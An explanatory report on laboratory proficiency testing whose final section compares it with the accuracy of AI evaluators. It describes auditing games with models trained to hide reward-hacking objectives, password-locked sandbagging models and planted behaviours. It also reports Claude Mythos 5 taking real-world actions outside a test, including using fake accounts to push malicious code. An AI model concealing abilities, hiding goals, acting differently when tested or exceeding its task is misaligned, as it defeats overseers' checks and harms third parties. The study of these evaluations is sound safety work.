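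Patients may be no better off if poor laboratories leave PT and switch to tests that nobody checks. *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (Westgard, 2008) discusses a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report warned that PT failures among doctors' offices might have fallen partly because problem laboratories were no longer inspected. From 1998 to 2004, the number of American laboratories doing only simple tests exempt from most federal rules grew by about 33,700. Westgard feared that the worst laboratories were moving into this group, but the figures do not show how many had previously failed PT.

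PT can also improve testing in a way that a comparison of new and experienced participants would not show. Peterson and colleagues cite evidence from CAP that laboratories use PT results to choose between methods. A method whose results vary between laboratories or differ from those of other methods tends to lose customers unless its manufacturer improves it. The improved version benefits every laboratory that buys it, including those new to PT and those that have never taken part.

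In Tholen and colleagues' analysis, this benefit would appear as an effect of calendar time, not experience. The weak effect of experience therefore suggests that individual laboratories learn little from each extra year of PT, but it doesn't show that PT is useless. Researchers could estimate the manufacturers' contribution by checking whether methods that did badly in PT later improved more than similar methods that no PT programme had covered.

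### From a failed test to a correction

PT can help patients most directly when a failure leads a laboratory to a fault it had not noticed. Suppose a laboratory's glucose results are all 9% too high. It fails a round, checks its instrument and finds that the calibrator has spoiled. Replacing the calibrator corrects its patients' results too. But patients benefit only if the fault also affects their samples and the laboratory finds the cause and corrects it.

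A 1987 CAP study, summarised by Peterson and colleagues, examined laboratories' investigations of repeated failures. In half of the investigations, laboratories found and corrected a technical problem, such as a fault in an instrument or method. They blamed the PT material or the test format in only 4.4%. A laboratory that keeps failing therefore usually has reason to look for a fault in its own work.

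Some corrections made after a PT failure can prevent many later errors. In Jenny and Jackson-Tarentino's (2000) study of unsatisfactory PT results, more than half of the laboratories used quality-control limits wider than the manufacturer recommended. With such wide limits, a laboratory may keep reporting results after its instrument has started to drift. If a PT failure leads it to tighten the limits, it will catch later faults sooner, including ones that PT would never have revealed.

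The most detailed evidence comes from the European cancer-testing schemes that Tack and colleagues studied. After each scheme from 2015 to 2018, the organisers asked every laboratory with a wrong or failed result what had happened. *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* covers the replies, which explained 514 of the 1,167 wrong or failed results. The table combines the figures for lung and colorectal cancer.

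| Cause given by the laboratory | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation, for example of a stained slide | 144 | 28% |
| Problem with the method | 105 | 20% |
| Problem with the PT material | 67 | 13% |
| Problem with reagents | 52 | 10% |
| Clerical error | 46 | 9% |
| Staff error | 36 | 7% |
| Equipment or other technical fault | 25 | 5% |
| Unknown or other | 39 | 8% |

Excluding clerical errors, problems with the PT material and unknown causes, about 70% of the results had causes that could also affect patients. The true share may be higher. The organisers had checked the material beforehand and other laboratories had tested it successfully, so some laboratories may have blamed the sample for their own mistakes. However, the laboratories explained fewer than half of their wrong or failed results, and those that replied may have investigated more carefully than the rest.

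The method problems are the clearest examples of faults that PT could help correct. In about 37 of the 105 cases, the laboratory did not know that its method could not detect the mutation in the sample. It would have missed that mutation in every patient who had it. Ordinary quality control might not reveal the problem, because a laboratory unaware of the limitation is unlikely to include that mutation among its controls.

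*Managing Deviating EQA Results*, which used the same survey, found that laboratories noticed 84% of the problems only when they reviewed the PT results. This is good evidence that PT gives laboratories information that their own checks do not. But the laboratories took no corrective action on 142 of the 514 results (28%). In about 68 of these cases, the laboratory had blamed its own interpretation or method, so it apparently knew of a fault that could affect patients.

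Some of the corrections, like the extra form checks at the African research centres, would have done more to raise proficiency testing scores than to help patients. For 26 of the 46 clerical errors, the laboratory arranged for a second person to check results before sending them to the organiser.

The corrections showed little sign of improving scores in the next round. Average scores did not change significantly, and laboratories that retrained staff after an error had 2.9 times the odds of a failed test (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 7.98). The retraining is unlikely to have made these laboratories worse. Those with the most serious problems were probably more likely to retrain staff, and the researchers tested so many links that some were likely to appear by chance.

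An improvement after a failure would also be hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues cite a 1994 Wisconsin study in which laboratories did better after unsatisfactory PT results had drawn attention to correctable problems. But a laboratory that always gets 10% of its results wrong, with independent errors, passes about 92% of rounds under the American rule, so it will probably pass the round after a failure even if it changes nothing.

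Delays can also prevent a laboratory from finding the cause of an error. A spoiled reagent may be gone by the time the score arrives. In 2007 some laboratories still reported having to test a new set of samples before receiving the results of the previous one. Peterson and colleagues recommended that organisers warn laboratories of a likely failure before releasing the official scores.

The 29 substances that the United States added to compulsory PT in 2025 could provide a better test of whether PT reduces errors. CAP already required its accredited laboratories to take part in PT for many tests that the federal rules did not cover, while other laboratories could choose. Each year, researchers could send portions of patients' samples from both groups to a reference laboratory. If PT reduces errors, the laboratories that joined only when the law required it should improve faster than those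 that had taken part for years.

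## Has variation between laboratories fallen, and why?

Results differ much less between laboratories than they did in the 1940s, and failure rates in American proficiency testing (PT) fell steeply in the ten years after it became compulsory. Some of the improvement came from staff getting better at their work. For blood tests such as haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), more of it probably came from manufacturers calibrating their kits to a common reference, which corrected the results of every laboratory that bought them. PT revealed the differences between laboratories, but for several tests, agreement has not improved despite years of PT.

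### From 1946 to the 1990s

In 1946, volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware tested 12 samples in a survey that, according to Peterson and colleagues, helped to launch proficiency testing in the United States. Belk and Sunderman published the results in 1947. About 60 laboratories measured nine substances in water-based solutions, according to the review *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*. On average, 35% of the results were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors.

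By 1994 more than 98% of chemistry results in the College of American Pathologists' (CAP's) programme were within the federal limits. The earlier survey used different limits, so the rise from 35% to 98% does not measure how much laboratories improved. Even so, 15% of the earlier survey's results were gross errors, which is poor by any standard.

CAP's figures for 1991 to 1994 are a better measure of change because the limits stayed the same throughout. Lawson and colleagues report that the average error in chemistry fell from 40.0% of the permitted limit to 34.8% in unaccredited laboratories, and from 34.3% to 29.2% in accredited ones. Both groups improved by about five percentage points in three years, which suggests a shared cause, such as better analysers.

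Chemists at the time gave much of the credit to better standards. In *Inaccuracies in Clinical Chemical Analysis*, Evenson (1988) wrote that government reference materials, highly specific reference methods and routine checks for substances that interfere with a test had contributed significantly to 25 years of improvement. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the CAP figures.

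Published figures for glucose also suggest a long-term fall in variation. Rej (1995) gave a coefficient of variation (CV) of 6.9% between laboratories in New York. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* (2017) gives 2.5%, based on PT programmes and other studies. But the 2.5% leaves out the laboratories' biases, which the paper lists separately as ranging from 6% too low to 7% too high. If laboratories were spread evenly across that range, the total CV would be about 4.5%. Variation would then have fallen by about a third, rather than by the nearly two-thirds obtained by comparing the two published CVs.

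### American failure rates after 1994

The first national figures improved too quickly for better instruments to be the main reason. CMS reported that the share of PT scores with no failures rose from 69.4% in 1995 to 87.4% in 1996. Many doctors' offices were new to PT, and CMS described the rise as consistent with the start-up of testing. It expected smaller gains afterwards.

The longest record for small laboratories comes from the American Proficiency Institute, which sells proficiency tests to doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals with fewer than 200 beds. Its president compared customers' failure rates in 1994 and 2004 (Edson, 2005, in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*).

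| Share of laboratories that failed | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Urine culture | 35% | 7.3% |
| Gonorrhoea culture | over 23% | 6% |
| Throat culture | nearly 15% | under 3% |
| Strep A antigen (a test for strep throat) | 10% | nearly 1% |
| Cholesterol | nearly 19% | 3.2% |

Edson found similar improvements for glucose, sodium, potassium, creatinine and haemoglobin. A CDC review of national scores from 1994 to 2005, which Peterson and colleagues mention, also found improvement for most tests.

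The comparison begins in the year when many of these laboratories took their first compulsory test, so part of the fall reflects the learning curve that CMS described. Attrition probably contributed too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. It could do so for cholesterol only if at least 16 of every 100 laboratories had left, and all of those had failed.

The results for bacterial cultures are useful because manufacturers cannot improve them by recalibrating a test. Staff spread urine on a plate, wait for colonies to grow and identify what has grown. The fall from 35% to 7.3% therefore suggests that staff became more skilled, that offices with less skilled staff stopped growing cultures, or that the samples became easier. Edson's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

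Hospital laboratories did not share in the improvement, at least from 1999 to 2003. In *Clinical Lab Quality*, the 2006 report that Westgard discussed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used federal PT data to count laboratories that failed two rounds in a row or two out of three. The share that failed rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among laboratories inspected by CAP, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those inspected by the main hospital accreditor. It fell among laboratories inspected by state agencies and by COLA, which mostly inspect doctors' offices.

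Stricter limits cannot explain the rise, because the federal limits did not change in those years. Longer test menus might, because GAO counted laboratories with failures rather than failures per test, so a hospital that added ten tests had ten more chances to be counted as failing. The set of laboratories that each accreditor inspected also changed from year to year. The figures therefore do not prove that hospital testing got worse, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that each further year of compulsory PT makes laboratories more accurate.

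### Two components of variation

Laboratories' results can disagree because they use different methods, or because laboratories using the same method get different results. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

total CV² = (CV between methods)² + (CV within a method)²

Suppose methods differ by 6% and laboratories using the same method differ by 4%. The total variation is √(36 + 16), or about 7.2%. The table shows how the total changes when either component shrinks.

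| Between methods | Within a method | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 4% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 2% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the manufacturers have recalibrated their kits, and total variation falls by more than a third although no laboratory has changed how it works. In the third row, every laboratory has halved its own scatter, which would take a great deal of training and maintenance, but the total falls by only about an eighth. The larger component dominates the total because the formula squares each component before adding them.

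Variation within methods can also exceed variation between them, as it did in the 2009 survey of vitamin D tests. On fresh-frozen serum, the averages of the four peer groups were fairly close, but Jones and Weykamp report scatter within the groups of 10.5% to 23.6%. Weighted by the number of laboratories, the CV was about 6% between methods and 14% within them, for a total of about 15.5%. Perfect agreement between the four methods would have reduced the total only to 14%. To improve vitamin D results much further, laboratories or manufacturers had to reduce the scatter among users of the same kit.

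Ordinary peer-group scoring can reveal that kind of scatter, but not a difference between methods.

### How haemoglobin A1c was standardised

Laboratories measure HbA1c, which is haemoglobin with glucose attached, by several methods. Some separate it from ordinary haemoglobin by electric charge, while others identify it by its structure, for example with antibodies. These methods do not all measure exactly the same molecules, so two careful laboratories could report different levels for the same patient.

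The disagreement mattered because doctors wanted to use targets from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large American trial that linked lower HbA1c to fewer complications. Those targets were of little use to a doctor whose laboratory measured on a different scale. According to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)*, American clinical chemists set up a committee in 1993 to make results traceable to the trial, and the resulting National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program finished that work in 1996. The international federation of clinical chemists started a group in 1995 to develop a reference system, and international agreements in 2007 and 2010 made it the only recognised reference system.

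A reference laboratory measures HbA1c in blood by the reference method. Manufacturers use the results to assign values to their calibrators, the samples of known content used to set an analyser's scale. A hospital that buys the kit then gets results on the reference scale without doing anything new. All manufacturers should now calibrate their methods to values from one of 15 international reference laboratories, according to *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*.

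PT can show whether the traceability chain is intact, but only with suitable samples. In 2015 INSTAND, one of the two organisations that run PT for German medical laboratories, switched from processed blood to fresh whole blood with reference values. Each laboratory was then scored on its distance from the reference value rather than from the average for users of the same kit, so the scores could reveal a kit that read too high.

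Germany also cut the permitted error for HbA1c from 10% to 3% (Luppa, Zeller and colleagues, 2024, *Quality assessment of glucose measurement with regard to epidemiology and clinical management*). The diagnostic threshold for diabetes is 48 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol), or 6.5% in the older units. For a patient whose true level is 44 mmol/mol, a 10% error could give a result of 48.4 and a mistaken diagnosis of diabetes, while a 3% error could give at most 45.3.

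Each of these steps depended on the others. Without a reference method, manufacturers would have had no common scale to calibrate to. With processed blood, nobody could have distinguished a badly calibrated kit from one whose results the processing had distorted. With a limit of 10%, a kit that read 6% high would have caused its users little trouble, so its manufacturer would have had less reason to correct it.

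Germany also could not have introduced a 3% limit while the kits still differed by 6%. Laboratories with the worst-calibrated kits would have failed however carefully they worked, and more training would not have helped them.

Results have since moved closer together. In 2008 Peterson and colleagues still listed HbA1c among the tests whose methods were biased relative to a reference method. The first EurA1c trial later sent samples at two HbA1c levels to 2,166 laboratories in 17 European countries, which used methods from 24 manufacturers. It found little bias overall, though results still varied between laboratories, and some countries and methods did better than others.

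In Germany, the scatter of HbA1c results fell between 2015 and 2022. Luppa and colleagues found the clearest trend for methods that use antibodies (p = 0.021), which 61% of the laboratories used. They call the fall significant for ion-exchange methods, which separate haemoglobin by charge, but their table gives p = 0.051. The third type of method showed no significant trend. The switch to fresh blood caused some laboratories to leave the scheme, so the later results may come from a slightly better group.

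In the 2017 paper on diabetes classification, laboratories' biases for HbA1c ranged from 3% too low to 2.5% too high, less than half the range for glucose. But the CV was larger for HbA1c (3.5%) than for glucose (2.5%). This is what we would expect if standardising calibration had brought the HbA1c methods closer together but done little to reduce random scatter. The comparison is rough, because some of the apparent bias for glucose may come from processed PT samples.

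Better instruments can reduce the scatter that remains after calibration. According to the 2017 paper, some methods could already achieve a CV of 2%. *Detectability of and interference by major and minor hemoglobin variants* describes an analyser whose results varied by 0.6% to 1.0% over 20 working days. That was one instrument in a formal evaluation, so its performance is closer to the best that laboratories can achieve than to what they usually achieve.

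In the same evaluation, the analyser's CV was only 0.4% to 0.6% in the older percentage units. CVs in the old and new units cannot be compared directly, because the two scales have different zero points, so the same scatter is a different percentage of the result. A variation of 1 mmol/mol at the diabetic threshold is a CV of 2.1%, but in the older units it is about 0.09 at a level of 6.5, or 1.4%. A country that changed units could therefore appear to have cut its variation by a third, or raised it by half, without any change in its laboratories' performance.

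Cholesterol has a similar history. It also has a reference method, and the US CDC coordinates a network of laboratories where manufacturers can check their calibration against it. By the time Rej's inspectors collected patients' samples in New York, the average bias was only 1.5%. But PT for cholesterol was also compulsory from 1994, so the fall in the failure rate Edson reported could have come from better kits, PT or both. HbA1c is more informative because federal law still did not require PT for it in 2008, although CAP's own rules went further.

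### Improvement without new kits

Laboratories can also improve when the method stays almost the same. China's national tuberculosis laboratory sends strains of the bacterium to other laboratories and asks which drugs would kill them. Song, Zhao and colleagues analysed 13 rounds of this testing in *Proficiency of phenotypic drug susceptibility testing for Mycobacterium tuberculosis in China, 2008–2021* (2024). The share of correct answers rose significantly for seven of the nine drugs. For ethambutol, a standard drug, the average ranged from 76% to 98% across rounds.

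All 33 laboratories in 2008 grew the bacteria on the same kind of solid egg-based medium, and about four-fifths were still using it in 2021, so new technology cannot explain most of the improvement. The departure of weak laboratories cannot explain it either, since the number taking part rose from 33 to 546. Newcomers seem to have lowered the average at first. Results were worse in 2010 and 2011 than in the two years before, when most participants were provincial laboratories, many with experience from earlier national surveys.

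PT was only one of the changes. The national laboratory trained provincial staff, who trained staff in cities and counties, and any laboratory with a wrong answer had to find the cause. In 2010 more than half the laboratories reported contaminated strains, often because provincial staff had regrown the bacteria before sending them on. This became rare after training, but the improvement was in how test samples were prepared, so it may have raised scores without helping patients. The strains also differed from round to round, and some sets were probably easier than others.

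The exceptions were pyrazinamide (p = 0.79) and kanamycin (p = 0.12). Kanamycin is probably not a real exception, because laboratories got better at recognising both resistant and susceptible strains. The overall score did not rise significantly, most likely because resistant strains, which laboratories had found harder, made up 12 of 29 strains in 2017, up from 5 of 30 in 2012.

The problem with pyrazinamide is the test itself. It works only in acid conditions, and if staff add too many bacteria, the liquid becomes less acid and the drug seems not to work. Bacteria also clump together, which makes the number added hard to control. Song and colleagues included pairs of identical strains, and in every round but the last, laboratories gave matching answers for fewer than about 90% of the pairs. Laboratories that so often get different results for identical strains cannot consistently agree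 with each other. Repeated PT rounds revealed this problem but did not give staff a better method.

Laboratories in the United States develop their own tests for rare inherited disorders because no manufacturer sells an approved kit there. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* (Oglesbee, Cowan and colleagues, 2017) covers PT results from 2004 to 2014. CAP sent laboratories the same sample for malonylcarnitine, a marker of one such disorder, in 2008 and again in 2012. Their results differed widely both times. But for 18 of the 19 laboratories that tested it twice, the two sets of results were strongly correlated (r = 0.84), so a laboratory that read high in 2008 usually read high in 2012. These laboratories were fairly consistent with their own earlier results, but they still disagreed with one another after four more years of PT.

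The same laboratories did become better at diagnosis. In amino acid tests, they called a sample from an affected patient normal 44 times in 1,663 over the ten years, but only once in more than 850 since 2010. The rate before 2010 was therefore about 5%. New equipment is unlikely to explain the improvement, because most laboratories kept the same type of analyser. The loss of laboratories that stopped taking part before 2010 is also an unlikely explanation, because the analysis left them out. Staff may have learned from PT, from patients or from each other. Easier samples may also have helped.

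### How much credit does PT deserve?

Glucose testing is evidence against PT being the main cause of falling variation, because tests with PT did not improve more than tests without it. PT is compulsory in Germany, but Luppa and colleagues found no significant fall in variation there between 2010 and 2022, either in central laboratories (p = 0.69) or on the small devices that staff use near patients (p = 0.21). Over roughly the same period, the meters that patients use at home became more accurate. PT does not cover home testing, but in 2013 an international standard began to require that 95% of a meter's results fall within 15% of a laboratory's, or within 15 mg/dL at low glucose levels. Manufacturers had to meet the standard before selling their meters.

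Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. German laboratories may have had little room to improve their glucose measurements by 2010. Luppa and colleagues also express each result as a number of standard deviations from the target, but do not say whether they fixed the standard deviation or recalculated it for each round. If they recalculated it, the spread would look much the same even if the laboratories' results had moved closer together. The evidence on home meters comes from published evaluations, which may cover better meters than the average patient owns.

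Automation probably explains part of the fall in variation, particularly for older tests. Finkel and Miller found that in the early 1970s, results from automated methods usually scattered much less than those from manual ones. An automated analyser measures out volumes more consistently than a technician with a pipette. The effect of automation is hard to separate from that of better kits, because the same company often sells both the analyser and the kits.

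Mergers and closures can reduce variation without making any laboratory more accurate. Suppose half of all laboratories use a method that reads 6% high and the other half use one that reads 6% low, so the CV between methods is 6%. If a few large companies then buy most of the laboratories and switch them to the high-reading method, so that 90% of all laboratories use it, the CV between methods falls to 3.6%. With a scatter of 4% within each method, the total CV falls from 7.2% to 5.4%, but the average result, which used to be correct, is now 4.8% too high. A long fall in variation is therefore good evidence of accuracy only where the results have also been compared with a reference value, as in the German and European HbA1c surveys.

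PT's contribution also depends on how the organiser scores it. Some schemes accept any result within two or three standard deviations of the group's average. Jones and Weykamp point out that this gives users of an imprecise method wide limits and little reason to change to a better one. This scoring also makes the failure rate useless for measuring progress, because the limits narrow as the scatter falls.

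The strongest argument for PT is that without it nobody would have known what to standardise. The 1946 survey revealed differences large enough to persuade CAP to start its own programme. Jones and Weykamp describe how PT helped professional bodies to assess the quality of testing for HbA1c and creatinine (which doctors use to estimate kidney function), press for improvement and then check that it had happened. A manufacturer can test its kit in its own laboratory, but it needs results from hundreds of customers to learn how the kit performs in ordinary use.

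PT scores also gave GAO evidence on whether American laboratories had improved, which it could not get from inspection findings. CMS had revised its inspection requirements in January 2004, altered the older data to match and kept no backup of the originals. The private accreditors classified faults differently, with one treating 20% of its requirements as serious and another treating all of them as serious. PT scores were the only figures that GAO could compare across all the inspecting organisations, and they showed the rise in failures at hospital laboratories.

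## How accurate are AI evaluators, as far as anyone has tested?

Laboratories have used proficiency testing for eighty years, but AI evaluators (the people and organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour) have taken part in only a handful of comparable exercises. In these, the organisers trained a behaviour into a model and scored evaluators on whether they found it. Average success rates across all the models in an exercise have ranged from about a fifth to three-quarters, though some methods did much better on particular models. One team also had to judge three harmless models and wrongly flagged all three. Nobody knows how often evaluators are right in their ordinary work, because there is no list of correct answers for commercial models.

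### Who evaluates AI models, and for whom

METR, a non-profit, is one of the best-known evaluators. Before the AI company Anthropic deployed its model Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still concluded, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

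Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, itself an evaluator, argues that this misses risks that arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Developers have begun to give evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

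A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Critics told NPR that the access was much narrower than OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For example, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

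Governments are also creating demand for outside audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to Anthropic, which signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies that signed it also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

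A compliance audit seems more like a laboratory inspection than a proficiency test. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without learning whether those tests detect dangerous behaviour.

### One hidden objective, four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then trained it to conceal this. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model. Four human teams who did not know the objective searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

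Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on another. The exercise had an advantage over most PT because the organisers had put the behaviour in the model themselves and did not need a peer group's average to decide which teams were right.

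### A team that flagged every harmless model

The teams in that exercise were not given any harmless models to judge, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model that had seemed too weak to do harm.

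The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers confirmed that each sandbagger still had the ability by requiring it to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging.

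In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models, mainly because their odd habits made the transcripts look suspicious.

Someone who called all five models harmless would have got three right. A person tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the game does not prove that the team was worse than chance. The team flagged all three harmless models, but with so few cases, evaluators' true false-alarm rate could be as low as 29%.

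The red team was also trying to win. In a trial game where it made little effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, though one sandbagger still went undetected. The final game is therefore a better guide to how evaluators would perform with a developer who wanted to deceive them than with a cooperative one. As with the firearms examiners' tests, the error rate depends heavily on how difficult the organiser makes the test.

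In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. If it kept its earlier correct answer, all three mistakes were again false alarms.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single worked example from the test, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may not have to find out whether it was sandbagging, since they can train it before measuring it. But they would need the developer's permission, and training might work less well on a model that sandbagged for its own reasons than on one locked with a password.

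### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are expensive and cannot search the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tested an automated evaluator, an AI agent that questions other models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One copy invented citations about AI safety, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

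The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It listed ten guesses at the end of every run, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. The table shows results for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue* | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus asking the model to write the user's next message* | 53.2% |
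| Conversation, plus writing the start of the model's reply* | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

*A second AI model wrote the prompts.

More access did not always help, since tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that need only its text. The three text methods did no better than ordinary conversation without the second model to write prompts, partly because the agent seldom used them well. An evaluator's skill may therefore matter as much as the access a company grants.

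The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, so there is no good reason to treat either figure as the agent's real accuracy.

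Repeating a search did not necessarily help either, because runs can share a blind spot, just as laboratories can share a faulty calibrator. With conversation alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. It also rarely noticed when a model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's next message, with a second model's help, it found this behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, because the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

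These success rates overstate the agent's accuracy in some respects. A developer who received ten suspicions would have to work out which, if any, was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model. The researchers also developed their tools partly on 12 of the models, and the results include at least some of them. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably find more.

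Planted behaviours also raise a problem much like commutability. The narrow training used to plant them can leave clear traces inside a model, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that develop by accident. An evaluator could then do well on test models and badly on real ones, just as an instrument can give different results for processed serum than for patients' blood.

### When several institutes test together

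The nearest equivalent to a proficiency testing round would be for several evaluators to test the same model independently and compare results. Government institutes have run joint tests since a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes that pilot as a proof of concept. The institutes' third exercise was only partly an independent comparison of this kind.

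*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise involving eight countries and the European Commission. One part tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 158 tasks written in English and translated into eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two agents, and participants checked the results in the languages they knew. Two other AI models also judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Three members ran the tests for the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

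Results differed widely between languages and models. UK AISI reports a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Because the evaluators were not testing the same thing, an agent that did worse in Korean than in French may have been less safe in Korean, or the people marking the Korean results may have been stricter. Several institutes would have to mark the same transcripts to tell which.

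The scores also depended on what counted as a pass. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, even though refusing leaked nothing. If an agent completed 40 of 100 harmless tasks safely, refused 20 and did something harmful in the other 40, its pass rate would be 40% under these rules but 60% if refusals counted as passes. Houston's inconclusive bullet comparisons posed the same scoring problem.

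Seah and colleagues measured how often AI judges disagreed with human markers about whether an agent had passed. But the humans could see the judges' verdicts, which may have swayed them and made the judges look more accurate than they were. Blinded rechecking of tuberculosis slides avoids this problem. After a later exercise with one partner, Singapore AISI noted that human and automated verdicts can also differ because people have different opinions about a task and its context.

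A recent incident gave two organisations reason to examine the same model's behaviour. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

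Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often detected that they were being tested. Laboratories take extra care with samples they recognise as tests, but in AI evaluation the model being evaluated may be what behaves differently. If so, two evaluators could agree on a model's score and both be wrong about how it behaves in ordinary use.

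### Checking a conclusion without an answer key

Evaluators also review developers' conclusions about risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues through a chain of eight claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

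The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their agreement is much weaker support than it appears, because their main reason will apply less as models become more capable.

Anthropic claimed that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, partly because its own assessment had not found any. The value of that result depends on how often such a search succeeds. If there is a 10% chance that a model hides something serious, and a search that detects such behaviour 58% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a 22% detection rate, it falls to about 8%. Anthropic's assessment was probably more thorough than Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, but nobody can do this calculation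 properly without knowing the assessment's detection rate.

Waiting to see what happens would not settle who was right either. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and still 90% if the risk is 10%. A wrong estimate of the risk of a rare event can therefore go unnoticed for years, whereas a second measurement can expose a laboratory's wrong glucose result.

METR has not approved everything Anthropic wrote. An earlier Anthropic report called the catastrophic risk from AI automating research very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed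 Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This record is evidence of METR's independence, but not of its accuracy.

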